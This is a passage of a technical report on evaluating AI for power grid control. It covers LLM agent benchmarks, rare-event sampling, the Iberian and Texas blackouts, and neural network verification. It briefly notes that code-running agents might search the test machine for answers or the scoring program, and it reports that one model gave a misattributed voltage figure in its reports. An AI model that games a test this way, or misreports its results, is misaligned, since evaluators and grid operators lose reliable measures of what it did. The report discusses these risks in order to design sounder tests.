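If ten of the outages on an agent's list are among the worst 20, but the agent simulated only six of those ten, it gets credit for six. This matters because a language model can write a convincing list without calculating anything. The rule also penalises an agent that finds dangerous outages but never submits them.

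| Method | Outages simulated | Share of the worst 20 simulated | Share simulated and submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule: lines with the highest loading | 80 | 51.9% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 80 | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Random choice | 80 | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Command-R | 19 | 13.1% | 1.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 28 | 1.3% | 1.3% |

A fixed rule beat every language model in these tests from June 2026. GPT-5.5 could have matched the rule by calling the tool that ranks pairs by loading, then simulating the first 80 pairs. Qwen3.5 got the same scores as a script that simulated the top of the other tool's list. That script did hardly better than choosing at random. Command-R found more dangerous outages than Qwen3.5 with a quarter as many simulations, but it submitted its list in only one of eight cases.

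Those eight cases used the same grid with different demand and generation. GPT-5.5's result had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points across them, compared with 2.4 for the simple rule. Because the cases were about equally hard for the rule, much of GPT-5.5's variation probably came from its own changing choices. Running the same case several times would show whether it did.

The test uses the linear power flow approximation and ignores voltage limits, so it covers only part of a real security study. None of the language models tried to reduce the danger by shifting generation, although they had a tool for it. A script that shifted generation lowered the remaining violations by 7.7%.

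### Repeated runs of the same agent

Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues (2026) ran each agent ten times in *PowerAgentBench-Dyn*, keeping the grid, the simulator and the scoring fixed. They call a result reproducible if the scores are stable across runs, even if the agent takes different steps each time.

In one task, the agent repairs a faulty simulation model of a solar plant by adjusting four settings in at most five attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all ten runs, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in nine. In another task, the agent picks out and simulates the three most dangerous of ten short circuits, then tests possible remedies. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded every time, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 nine times, and Haiku 4.5 seven times. Most of Haiku's failures came from errors in operating the simulation software, not from misjudging the danger.

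Ten runs are enough to identify an unreliable agent, but too few to rank the good ones. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 35% chance of succeeding in all ten runs, since 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

Fixing the seed does not guarantee repeatable results from language models that run on a provider's computers. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), researchers sent the same request 50 times with the same seed. The first three replies each contained a different program, and only 18 of the 50 were fully correct. Providers also update their models, so the same test may give different results a few months later.

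A report can be wrong even when every calculation is repeatable. In *AgentiGrid*, Tsybina, Brunhoeber and colleagues (2026) had four language models study faults on a 10,000-bus grid in 120 sessions. The models issued the right commands and reached the right verdict in every session, and repeated simulations gave identical outputs. However, the instructions were simple and named the bus and the exact time of the fault.

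They then checked whether each number in the reports came from the recorded results. All of the numbers in GPT-6 Luna's reports did, but 5.9% of those in GLM-5.3's did not. Most of these were correct but missing from the record. In two sessions, however, GLM-5.3 reported the grid's lowest voltage, 0.963 per unit, as the voltage of a bus that was actually at 1.096. An added load then lowered that bus to 0.937, so the drop appeared to be 0.026 instead of 0.159.

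*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) recommends that every summary be traceable to the underlying data. Traceability would not have caught this mistake, because 0.963 was a real result for another bus. A checker has to confirm which piece of equipment each number describes. *PowerBench* (2026) found a related weakness in agents that analyse records from several devices. Many of their failures occurred after they had retrieved the right evidence.

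### Errors and loopholes in the test itself

An agent that can run code might look for the answers on the test computer. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) therefore removes the answers and the scoring program from the agent's workspace instead of just telling the agent not to read them. The agent could still search the rest of the computer, so the paper recommends stronger isolation for competitions.

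The benchmark covers 41 kinds of power-engineering task and generates fresh cases from a private seed. Three agents scored at least as well on the fresh cases as on the public ones, so there was no sign that they had memorised the public answers. Each agent ran only once per case, so the variation between runs is unknown.

Trashchenkov repeats a run only after a technical failure, such as a lost connection. Repeating it after a wrong answer would inflate the score. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time would pass 94% of tasks if the best of three independent attempts counted.

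The scoring program can also be wrong. In one case, all three agents located a fault on the same section of a line, and the program rejected their correct answer because it had incorrectly determined which sensors would register the fault current. Its built-in check missed the error because the reference solution relied on the same faulty code. When every agent fails a task in the same way, Trashchenkov now checks the test for errors before counting the failure against the agents.

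## What can tests say about rare extreme events?

An operator may want a learned controller to cause less than one blackout in a century, but most tests cover only a few simulated years. If a controller fails in a share p of all weeks, and the weeks are independent, its chance of completing n weeks without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A controller that fails in 3/n of runs has about a 5% chance of completing n test runs without a failure, and a controller with a higher failure rate has a smaller chance. After n clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n.

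If a controller completed all 208 week-long scenarios of the 2026 L2RPN challenge, the result would rule out only failure rates above about 1.4% a week, or roughly one failure every 16 months. A controller that fails once in 200 weeks would still have a 35% chance of completing all 208. A single failure in the 208 weeks would raise the bound to about 2.3%. Showing that the rate is below one failure in 10,000 weeks takes about 30,000 simulated weeks without a failure, or 575 years of operation.

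The bound also applies only to the kinds of weeks in the test. If the simulator never produces an ice storm, even 30,000 weeks without a failure are no evidence that the controller can handle one.

### Too many combinations to test one by one

Testers could try to simulate every dangerous combination of outages instead of waiting for one to occur by chance. The challenge grid has 186 lines, so there are 186 ways to lose one line, 17,205 ways to lose two and 1,055,240 ways to lose three. Including the 62 generators raises the number of three-outage combinations to about 2.5 million.

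If one power flow calculation takes 10 milliseconds, a computer can check the loss of every possible set of three lines in about three hours. Testing a controller takes much longer because each run must simulate the hours after the outages, while the controller acts. At one minute per run, testing every set of three would take two years on one processor and would cover only one pattern of demand and one arrangement of the substations. Outages can also come one after another, and a controller that copes with two simultaneous failures may not cope when the second comes an hour after the first.

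Researchers can examine very large numbers of cases when they do not need to run a controller in each one. SMC España's *La transición hacia las energías limpias en Europa podría aumentar el riesgo* (2026) describes a *Joule* study that analysed billions of possible triggering events on the European grid, with carbon emissions ranging from today's level to zero. The study found that the grid could become more vulnerable to blackouts as emissions fall. Spending an extra €1.1 to 2.5 billion a year on stability and transmission could reduce that risk.

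### Drawing dangerous cases more often

Plain sampling draws scenarios as often as they would occur naturally and counts the failures. If the failure probability is p, the standard error after n runs, as a share of p, is roughly

1 / √(np)

Estimating a failure probability with a relative error of 10% requires about 100 observed failures. If the probability is 1 in 100,000 per run, that takes about 10 million runs. If each run simulates one week and takes three minutes, all of them would take 57 years on one processor or three weeks on 1,000 processors.

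Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by drawing dangerous scenarios more often and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose one day in 1,000 brings a severe storm, and the grid blacks out on one stormy day in 100 but never on a calm day. The daily probability of a blackout is then 1 in 100,000. If the tester draws a storm on half of the simulated days, 20,000 runs contain about 10,000 storms and 100 blackouts.

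The test drew storms 500 times too often, so each blackout must count for less. Its weight is the likelihood ratio, the natural probability of the scenario divided by its probability in the test. For a storm this is 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, and the estimate is

100 × 0.002 / 20,000 = 1 / 100,000

The standard error is again about 10%, but with 500 times fewer runs than plain sampling. In general, the estimate is

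(1/N) Σ F(zₖ) · p(zₖ) / q(zₖ)

where zₖ is the scenario in run k, F is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it does not, p is the scenario's natural probability and q its probability in the test. Every scenario that could cause a failure must have some chance of appearing in the test.

The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the tester misjudges what is dangerous. Suppose calm days also have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a blackout, which doubles the true probability. The test includes only about 10,000 calm days, so there is a 90% chance that none has a blackout. The estimate would then be half the true value, but its apparent error would still be about 10%.

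### Learning where the danger is

The cross-entropy method uses trial runs to choose which scenarios to draw more often. *Counterfactual Screening of Rare Secondary Overloads in Power Grids* (Almada, Pagnier and colleagues, 2026) applies it to short circuits between one phase of a line and the ground, using a 240-bus model of the western US grid. Protection equipment disconnects that phase for a fraction of a second. This is usually harmless, but the power swings that follow can overload another line or a transformer.

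In this study, a scenario consists of a faulted line, drawn from 329 with equal probability, and a time until reconnection, which averages 0.1 seconds. In each round of trial runs, Almada and colleagues drew 250 scenarios, simulated ten seconds of each and added up the time that each monitored line spent above its limit, so two lines overloaded for six seconds each count as 12 seconds. They kept the 25 scenarios with the highest totals and shifted the sampling probabilities towards the lines and reconnection times in that group. After 20 rounds, they fixed the probabilities, drew a fresh batch and weighted each failure by its likelihood ratio.

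For example, suppose the trial runs raise the probability of drawing one line from 1/329 to 5% and the average fault duration from 0.1 to 0.5 seconds. For a fault of 0.6 seconds on that line, the likelihood ratio is about 0.061 for the line and 0.041 for the duration. If this scenario causes a failure, it counts as 0.061 × 0.041 ≈ 0.0025 of a failure.

The table compares the method with plain sampling. A run counts as a failure if its total overload time exceeds the value in the first column. The cross-entropy runs include the 5,000 trial runs.

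| Overload time | Probability, cross-entropy | Probability, plain sampling | Runs, cross-entropy | Runs, plain sampling | Gain in computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5.60% | 5.61% | 30,000 | 125,000 | 5.0 times |
| 0.5 s | 2.63% | 2.64% | 45,000 | 175,000 | 4.4 times |
| 5 s | 0.77% | 0.79% | 110,000 | 250,000 | 2.3 times |
| 10 s | 0.27% | 0.29% | 160,000 | 300,000 | 2.0 times |

The gain from the cross-entropy method shrank as the event became rarer, although the method is meant for rare events. The trial runs favour scenarios with the most overload time, which are not necessarily the best ones for estimating how often the total passes a given threshold. At the ten-second threshold, plain sampling was more precise per run, and cross-entropy saved time only because it used fewer runs. Even this event follows about one fault in 350, so plain sampling could estimate its probability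 within 10% using about 35,000 runs. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much time the method would save for an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000.

*Real-Time Stochastic Assessment of Dynamic N-1 Grid Contingencies* (Almada, Pagnier and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier test of a rarer event, on a model of the Israeli grid with 32 buses and 36 lines. The estimated probability was 0.042% with 10,000 cross-entropy runs and 0.041% with 50,000 plain runs, and the cross-entropy runs took less than a fifth of the time. The plain estimate comes from only about 20 failures, so its standard error is about 22% of the estimate, and the close agreement is partly luck.

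### Agreement on a model that may be wrong

Agreement between two sampling methods helps confirm their calculations, but not the grid model they share. Almada, Pagnier and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a 118-bus model in *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening*. One version adds random noise at the ends of the faulted line to represent fast electrical effects that the simplified equations leave out. They assumed the strength of this noise rather than measuring it.

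The cross-entropy estimate of the probability of more than ten seconds of overload was about 2 in a million without noise and about 2 in 1,000 with it. This one modelling assumption changed the estimate by a factor of 1,000, far more than any sampling error in the study. Almada and colleagues intend their results for ranking faults by danger, not for giving operators probabilities.

They also point out a problem in their own table, which lists a plain-sampling estimate of 1.89 in a million from 50,000 runs for the version without noise. One failure in 50,000 runs would be 20 in a million, so this figure cannot be a simple count from a single batch.

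In the later 240-bus study, Almada and colleagues fitted the noise in their simplified model to detailed electromagnetic simulations. The detailed simulations take about half a minute to compute each simulated second, while a run of the simplified model takes about 0.19 seconds. For faults on lines not used in the fitting, the fit reduced the error in voltage angles and frequencies from 24–40% to about 10% on average. But this comparison measures errors in the grid's state at one moment, not in the probability of an overload. A model that is 10% off can still give the right probability, and even a nearly exact model can get it badly wrong if its small errors determine whether lines cross their limits.

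### Searching for the most probable failure

If a rare failure happens, the cause will probably be the most likely of the conditions that could produce it. Researchers can therefore search for that condition directly instead of drawing thousands of random cases. *Computing Rare Probabilities of Voltage Collapse* (2026) applies this method to patterns of demand that leave the grid without a stable operating state.

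Let λ stand for the uncertain loads, μ for their averages and Σ for how much they vary, separately and together. If the loads follow a normal distribution, the most probable failure is the point on the boundary of collapse that minimises

I(λ) = ½ (λ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (λ − μ)

The paper then approximates the boundary by a straight line or flat surface through that point. The probability of crossing it is

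Φ(−√(2I))

where Φ(−d) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls more than d standard deviations below its average. A more exact version also corrects for the curvature of the boundary.

On a two-bus grid, for example, the voltage collapses when λ₁² + 4λ₂ exceeds 4. If the loads average 0.5 and 0.3, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, the most probable failure is at about 0.70 and 0.88. This point is 0.61 away from the average, or 3.06 standard deviations, which gives a probability of collapse of about 0.11%. Correcting for the curved boundary raises the estimate to 0.13%.

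On a five-bus grid with six uncertain loads, the curved version estimated a probability of 1.56 in 10 billion for an event whose reference probability was 1.64 in 10 billion. The calculation took about a third of a second. At the speed the paper reports for plain sampling, an estimate within 10% would have taken about 45 years.

The reference value came from importance sampling centred on the most probable failure. Both calculations could miss a separate set of failures far from that point. The paper also tests a 118-bus grid in which only five loads varied. It reports that the calculation took 4.3 seconds but does not check its accuracy.

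### What changes with a learned controller

None of these four papers tested a learned controller. They study how the grid responds to a fault or a change in demand when nobody intervenes, so their savings in computing time may not carry over to controllers.

The cross-entropy method depends on near misses to guide its search towards failures. If longer faults cause longer overloads, for example, the trial runs can move gradually towards the dangerous scenarios. But a neural network may handle line loadings of 0.96 and 0.98 correctly and choose a disastrous action at 0.97. The neighbouring runs look safe, so they don't point the search towards the failure. Abrupt changes of action also create jumps and corners in the boundary between safe and unsafe cases, whereas the search for the most probable failure assumes a smooth boundary.

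The overload studies also simulate only ten seconds, while a controller makes hundreds of decisions in a week. Each retraining may change which scenarios are dangerous, so the tester would have to repeat the search.

### Probabilities that nobody knows

Importance sampling can correct for oversampling a scenario only if the tester knows how often the scenario occurs naturally, and records are too short to show this for extreme events. Suppose a controller fails when demand is at least five standard deviations above average. The probability of this is about 1 in 3.5 million under a normal distribution, but about 1 in 950 under a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extremes are more frequent (Student's t with four degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation). *Computing Rare Probabilities of Voltage Collapse* covers normal distributions and mixtures of them, but leaves heavy-tailed demand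 to future research.

The overload studies avoid part of this problem by assuming that a fault has already happened. Their probabilities are conditional on that fault, so to get a yearly rate, an operator must multiply them by the number of faults per year. The operator must also trust that the assumed durations are realistic and that the line reconnects successfully every time.

Multiplying the probabilities of individual failures is misleading when the failures have a common cause. Suppose two lines each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If the failures are independent, both lines fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. If a storm that disables both lines comes once in a million hours, the double failure is about 100 times as likely. A faulty software update or relay setting can also cause several failures at once, even at distant substations. The list of 17,205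 pairs includes the lines that a storm would hit together, but it doesn't give the probability of that happening.

Attacks have no natural frequency. If just one of the 17,205 pairs causes a blackout, a random double outage has a 0.006% chance of hitting it, but an attacker who knows about that pair will choose it. Testers can measure how often a controller fails under a particular kind of attack, but they cannot convert that rate into a number of blackouts per century.

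### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Testers can use real blackouts to check whether their scenarios would have included the danger that caused them. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the official investigation by the association of European transmission operators, calls it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage.

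Earlier that day, power had begun to swing back and forth across the grid. The French and Spanish operators damped these oscillations, but their measures reduced the load on the lines. Lightly loaded lines produce more reactive power than they absorb, so the voltage rose. Shunt reactors lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, but operators had disconnected some of them while the voltage was low during the oscillations. At 12:32 only about 58% of the Spanish reactor capacity was connected. Staff switched the reactors by hand and did not have time to connect the rest.

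Many solar and wind plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. Some conventional plants also provided less voltage control than the rules required. When high voltage disconnected a plant, the grid lost the reactive power that the plant had been absorbing, so the voltage rose further and disconnected others. The main losses came within 20 seconds:

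| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Loss of 355 megawatts in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Loss of 727 megawatts in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Loss of 928 megawatts in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and the peninsula loses synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The three losses of generation totalled 2,010 megawatts, about 8% of the 25,638 megawatts of Spanish demand that the trade publication Digital Substation reports as lost in the blackout. Automatic equipment then disconnected customers to stop the fall in frequency. Disconnecting customers could not solve a voltage problem, and it tends to raise the voltage further because it reduces the load on the lines.

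A collection of extreme-weather scenarios would probably have missed this blackout. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary of the investigation, lists causes including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generator disconnections, but not extreme weather. EPRI, a US research institute for the power industry, notes that fewer voltage-controlling plants were scheduled that day than on any other day in 2025. One plant had become unavailable the night before, and nobody replaced it.

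An N-1 study might well have included the first loss, because it began when a generator's transformer disconnected. But if the simulator had kept every other plant connected regardless of voltage, it would have shown a harmless loss of 355 megawatts and missed the chain reaction that followed. A simulator that assumed every plant followed the rules would also have missed it, because it would have disconnected plants at the wrong voltages. The investigators found that many protection settings differed from the requirements or did not suit the needs of the grid.

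The L2RPN environment has the same gap. It handles voltage control itself and does not disconnect plants for overvoltage, so replaying the demand and generation of 28 April would not have reproduced the blackout. Its scoring could also have been misleading, because it treats low line loadings as a sign of safety, while in Spain they contributed to the rise in voltage.

The overload studies could not have reproduced the Iberian blackout either. Almada and colleagues cite it as a reason for their 2025 work, but their model holds all voltages constant, and they list changing voltages among the features to add later. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, from the British energy research centre UKERC, recommends modelling voltages properly and knowing what small generators are doing. Information about small generators matters because they also disconnected in Spain, and the investigators had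 to estimate how much power they had supplied.

Testers might have found the right scenario in advance by studying near misses. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) quotes the head of an association of Spanish power companies, who says that weaknesses in voltage control had already caused multiple alerts. The companies are disputing blame with the grid operator, so the claim is not neutral evidence. If it is correct, testers could have started from the conditions during one of those alerts and gradually made them worse.

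Tests that stop when a blackout begins also leave out the recovery. Spain's competition regulator warned that the procedure for restoring power had never been fully tested (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). After the 2025 blackout, full restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation.

### The Texas freeze of February 2021

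In Texas, by contrast, the weather was extreme. Days of severe cold disabled many power plants and disrupted the gas supply that others depended on. The operator, ERCOT, had to cut off millions of customers to keep the whole grid from collapsing.

A scenario set with independently drawn plant failures would almost never contain such an event. If each of 100 plants has a 5% chance of being out of service, five are out on average, and 30 failing together is practically impossible. If a cold spell raises every plant's chance to 30%, an average of 30 are out. To include the freeze, a tester has to link the failures to the temperature and to the gas supply, which most grid simulators do not model.

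The 2025 study by Almada and colleagues mentions Texas alongside the Iberian blackout, but it simulates only line faults, over a period of seconds. The L2RPN opponents also attack only lines. A learned controller could pass all these tests without encountering a generation shortage.

Even a realistic version of the freeze would be hard to score under the L2RPN rules. Rearranging substations cannot replace missing power plants, so the safest decision may be to disconnect some customers early and in turns. The rules end a run as soon as a customer loses power, so a controlled power cut that saves the grid would score almost the same as a total blackout. Training under these rules would not teach a controller to prefer the controlled cut. A fairer score would measure how much demand went unserved and for how long.

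### Finding weaknesses without probabilities

Testers can learn from a controller's failure in a scenario even if they don't know how often that scenario occurs. If a controller blacks out a simulated grid after a particular pair of outages, engineers can repeat the run, find the bad decision and correct it. Pan and colleagues' learned attacker, for example, exposed a weakness in a competition-winning controller by defeating it with a single well-chosen cut.

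The rare-event methods also produce information that does not depend on exact probabilities. The search for voltage collapse finds the demand pattern that leads to it, so an operator can see which areas need more reactive power. The 240-bus study links each fault to the equipment it endangers. For instance, a fault on the line between buses 2 and 227 mainly threatens the connection between buses 61 and 65. Engineers can then examine that case with a detailed simulation. The ranking still depends on the model. In the comparison of the 118-bus versions, 45 lines had large overload times with noise and only eight did without it.

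Testers can also build scenarios from known causes. For the Iberian case, they could start with high voltage and lightly loaded lines, keep the solar plants from responding to voltage, delay the reactors by several minutes and set some plants to disconnect too early. Rerunning the scenario with one condition removed at a time would show which ones the controller cannot handle. For a case like the one in Texas, they could remove a growing share of the power plants over three days and find the point at which the controller stops making sensible decisions.

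Probabilities are still useful within such a scenario. Even if testers don't know how often a severe freeze occurs, they can simulate 1,000 versions of it, with different plants failing at different times, and might find that the controller loses control of the grid in 4% of them. An operator can compare that rate with another controller's, or decide that it is too high for any event that could plausibly happen.

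A search that finds no failure is harder to interpret, because it may have missed failures that exist. In PowerAgentBench-SS, for example, a simple search rule missed about half of the most dangerous double outages, which were known only because a separate program had simulated every pair. Testers can measure the reliability of other search methods by trying them on grids small enough to check every case, or on controllers with deliberately planted faults. If a method misses half of the known failures in these trials, finding none on a larger grid is weak evidence of safety. Ruling out every failure on the larger grid would take a formal proof.

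## Can safe behaviour be guaranteed instead of sampled?

A formal proof can cover every input in a stated range, including those that no test happened to draw. For a neural network f, a program called a verifier looks for the worst output over all inputs x in a set X:

y* = min over x in X of cᵀf(x)

where the numbers in c select the quantity of interest, such as the spare capacity on a line. If y* is above the required margin, the network meets the requirement for every input in X.

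Finding y* is hard because a neural network's output follows many different formulas, depending on which neurons are at zero. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and usually applies ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which turns negative sums into zero.

### Bounding a small network

Suppose a network receives two voltage readings, x₁ between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.8 and 1.0, and one neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The difference is at least 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1 and at most 1.1 − 0.8 = 0.3. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the output lies in [0, 0.3]. These two subtractions cover all of the infinitely many possible pairs of readings, so they prove, for example, that the output never exceeds 0.35. A limit of 0.25 does not hold, because readings of 1.1 and 0.8 produce an output of 0.3.

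Interval bound propagation repeats this calculation layer by layer. It is fast, but it ignores how the values of different neurons are related. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always zero, but the interval method treats the two neurons as independent and combines the lowest value of one with the highest value of the other, which gives [−0.3, 0.3]. Such errors accumulate over many layers until the bound is too wide to be useful.

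Loose bounds can still help when speed matters most. *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (2025) applies them to the grid's equations to identify cases where no combination of generator outputs satisfies the security limits.

Mixed-integer programming gives the exact answer. It describes each neuron with a variable b that can only be 0 or 1. If z is the difference x₁ − x₂ and y is the neuron's output, the conditions are

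y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ 0.3b, y ≤ z + 0.1(1 − b)

These force y to be zero when b = 0 and to equal z when b = 1. A solver then searches for the combination with the worst output, and in the example it finds that the difference between the two neurons is always zero. But every neuron that can be on either side of its bend adds another variable. A network with 400 such neurons has 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations, and although the solver can rule out most without trying them, the search may take too long.

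CROWN, which *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced, replaces each bend with two straight lines, one below it and one above. In the example,

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ 0.75z + 0.075

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Because the lines remain formulas in z, equal terms can partly cancel. The difference between the two neurons is at least

αz − (0.75z + 0.075) = (α − 0.75)z − 0.075

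The lower bound is −0.1 with α = 1 and −0.075 with α = 0.75, compared with −0.3 from the interval method. Splitting the range at z = 0 removes the remaining error. Both neurons output 0 when z is negative and z when it is positive, so their difference is zero in each part.

A later version, α,β-CROWN, automates the choice of α and the splitting. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) says the program usually starts by using PGD, the gradient attack, to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it calculates bounds, then splits the range wherever the bounds are too loose. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of the resulting parts at once. If time runs out before the program reaches an answer, the result is "unknown", which is neither a proof of safety nor evidence of a fault.

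### First proofs for power grids

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, introduced exact verification to power systems. Their neural networks classify a pattern of generation and demand as safe or unsafe, mostly under the N-1 criterion. For a network with 400 neurons on a 162-bus grid, the solver had not returned a result after 50 minutes. They then set 80% of the connection weights to zero and retrained the network, which cut the time to 22 seconds without losing accuracy.

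Their 9-bus example shows that a network can provably give the same classification throughout a region even though that classification is wrong at some points. Starting from minimum generation and demand, one network provably classified every point as safe until an input had moved 32.7% of the way to its maximum. On the actual grid model, unsafe points began at 31.7%, so the region certified as "classified safe" contained at least one unsafe point. A useful proof has to compare the network's output with the grid's limits, not just show that the output stays the same.

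Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis also used the solver to find errors for retraining. They added 1,152 misclassified points to the training data of a 9-bus network, which raised its accuracy from 97.8% to 99.5%. The share of test cases that a change of up to 10% could push into a wrong classification fell from 2.9% to 0.9%.

### Training a network that is easier to verify

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, verified networks that choose generator outputs, and made the worst case part of training. At each training step, CROWN calculates an upper bound on how far every voltage, line current and generator output could exceed its limits. Training then minimises

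ordinary error + Λ × average worst-case bound

where Λ sets the weight of the second term. This approach is known as certified training. Adversarial training penalises the bad inputs that an attack finds, while this penalty covers the whole range of inputs.

The main networks predict the voltage at every bus, and these voltages determine the line currents and generator outputs. After training, Giraud and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to find the tightest upper bound they could prove on the network's violations. They stopped each search after 100 seconds on the two smaller grids and 300 seconds on the two larger ones. The table compares ordinary and certified training, with violations in per unit.

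| Grid | Voltage violation, ordinary | Voltage violation, certified | Generator power violation, ordinary | Generator power violation, certified | Training time, ordinary | Training time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 3.44 | 0.13 | 68.89 | 0.73 | 1.4 h | 1.6 h |
| 118 buses | 1.32 | 0.38 | 70.98 | 2.32 | 1.3 h | 1.5 h |
| 300 buses | 2.73 | 0.37 | 171.85 | 17.20 | 5.9 h | 8.0 h |
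| 793 buses | 53.0 | 0.35 | 3,820 | 4.66 | 19.9 h | 28.3 h |

Certified training also eliminated line-current violations on the 57-bus grid and made the proven bound at least seven times smaller on the others.

These figures are upper bounds, so the real worst-case violations may be much smaller. A violation of 53 per unit would mean a voltage more than 50 times its nominal value, so most of that figure probably comes from loose bounds. The drop from 53 to 0.35 therefore shows that the network became much easier to verify, but it doesn't measure how much safer the network became. In 5,000 test cases on the 793-bus grid, the largest voltage violation was 0.01 per unit after ordinary training and 0.05 after certified training. The true worst case after certified training is therefore between 0.05 and 0.35, and 0.35 would be far outside any acceptable voltage range.

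Because the penalty is an average, individual components can still have large violations. On the 118-bus grid, more than 70% of the generator violations were below 0.5% of the generator's capacity, but one reached 10.83%. An operator can cap a generator's output at its limit, but cannot do the same for voltages and line currents because they follow from the physics of the whole grid.

Giraud and colleagues also trained networks that output only generator settings and leave the rest to a conventional power flow calculation. For these networks, certified training took about as long as ordinary training and reduced the proven generator power violations by about 45 to 89%. But the verifier cannot analyse the repeated steps of the power flow calculation, so the proof does not cover line currents.

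The networks that predict every voltage avoid this problem, but the demand their voltages imply at each bus may differ from the real demand. On the 793-bus grid, the average match between the two at individual buses fell from 89.5% to 84.9% with certified training. A proof that the predicted voltages are within limits therefore applies only partly to the actual voltages on the grid.

### What the proof leaves out

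The proofs by Giraud and colleagues cover one grid with fixed connections and loads between 60% and 100% of their nominal values. They no longer apply if a load leaves this range, a line goes out of service, or engineers retrain the neural network. They also assume that the line data are correct.

A proof that covers every possible input does not guarantee safety against false readings if it assumes that the inputs are true. Suppose the true load at a bus is 95 megawatts, but an attacker makes it appear to be 70. Both values are inside the proven range, so the neural network's answer satisfies the limits for a load of 70, but it may still overload a line that has to supply 95.

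These networks also make a single decision, while a controller acts again and again. To verify a series of decisions, a program can bound every state that the grid could reach after one step, then use that range as the starting point for the next. The overestimates accumulate, so the range may soon include unsafe states that the real grid would never reach. Li and colleagues describe an alternative that uses a Lyapunov function, a number V that measures how far the system is from its resting state. If a verifier proves that

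V(next state) < V(present state)

for every state in a suitable region except the resting state itself, the system keeps returning to rest. This requires a proof about only one step.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) verifies controllers that act on a wrong estimate of the state. It treats the estimate as the true state plus an error within known limits, and calculates the starting states from which the worst sequence of errors would cause a failure. For an aircraft that steers along a runway using camera images, the paper proves safety for error limits wide enough to include 99.68% of the errors in a test set. With limits that include 99.7%, the same controller is unsafe, but versions with different settings remain safe.

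In a second case, a rover had to avoid obstacles in the dark. Random sampling with 10,000 runs from each starting state missed many of the unsafe states that the proof method found. However, the method calculates a value at every point of a fine mesh. The rover needed 100 points for each of three state variables and for time, or 100 million in total. Bounding its neural network over that mesh took about half an hour. Each additional state variable would multiply the number of points by 100, so the method is far from practical for a transmission grid. In a grid, a consistent false data injection can also exceed the error limits, because it can shift the state estimate by any amount.

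### Correcting an action

An alternative to proving that the controller never proposes a bad action is to check each proposal during operation. A safety filter replaces the proposed action with the nearest one that satisfies

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(present state)

where h is the remaining distance to the limit and γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of that distance that one step may use up. Engineers call h a control barrier function.

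Suppose the upper voltage limit is 1.05, the present voltage is 1.03, and γ is 0.5. The margin is 0.02, so the next step must leave a margin of at least 0.01, and the voltage may rise to 1.04 at most. If each kilovar of reactive power raises the voltage by 0.005 and the controller proposes adding 3 kilovars, the filter reduces this to 2. The margin can shrink from step to step but never becomes negative, as long as the grid model is right and a permitted action exists.

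Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026), in *Power System CBFs*, built such a filter for grid models that include generator dynamics and bus voltages. They combined it with a proof, calculated in advance, that bounds every state the filtered system can reach, and demonstrated the combination on a two-area system and a 39-bus grid. Earlier proofs of this type had covered grids of up to 30 buses, without a filter.

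The proof assumes that disturbances and their rates of change have known limits, and that the equations are smooth. Albustami and colleagues exclude switching events and devices that suddenly reach a hard limit. The method therefore suits controllers that make continuous adjustments to generators or inverters better than those that rearrange substations. A filter can partly reduce a continuous command, for example from 3 kilovars to 2, but it can't do the same to a switching command because a line is either open or closed.

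When the true state is uncertain, *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) applies the condition to every plausible state. In the example, if the voltage could be anywhere from 1.02 to 1.04, the filter must allow for 1.04, where the margin is only 0.01. The voltage may then rise by 0.005, so the filter permits 1 kilovar. In tests reported in *Secure Safety Filter* (2025), a drone with two sensor units stayed out of unsafe areas while one unit was under attack. This protection depends on a second source of data that the attacker has not reached.

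### Simulating an action before using it

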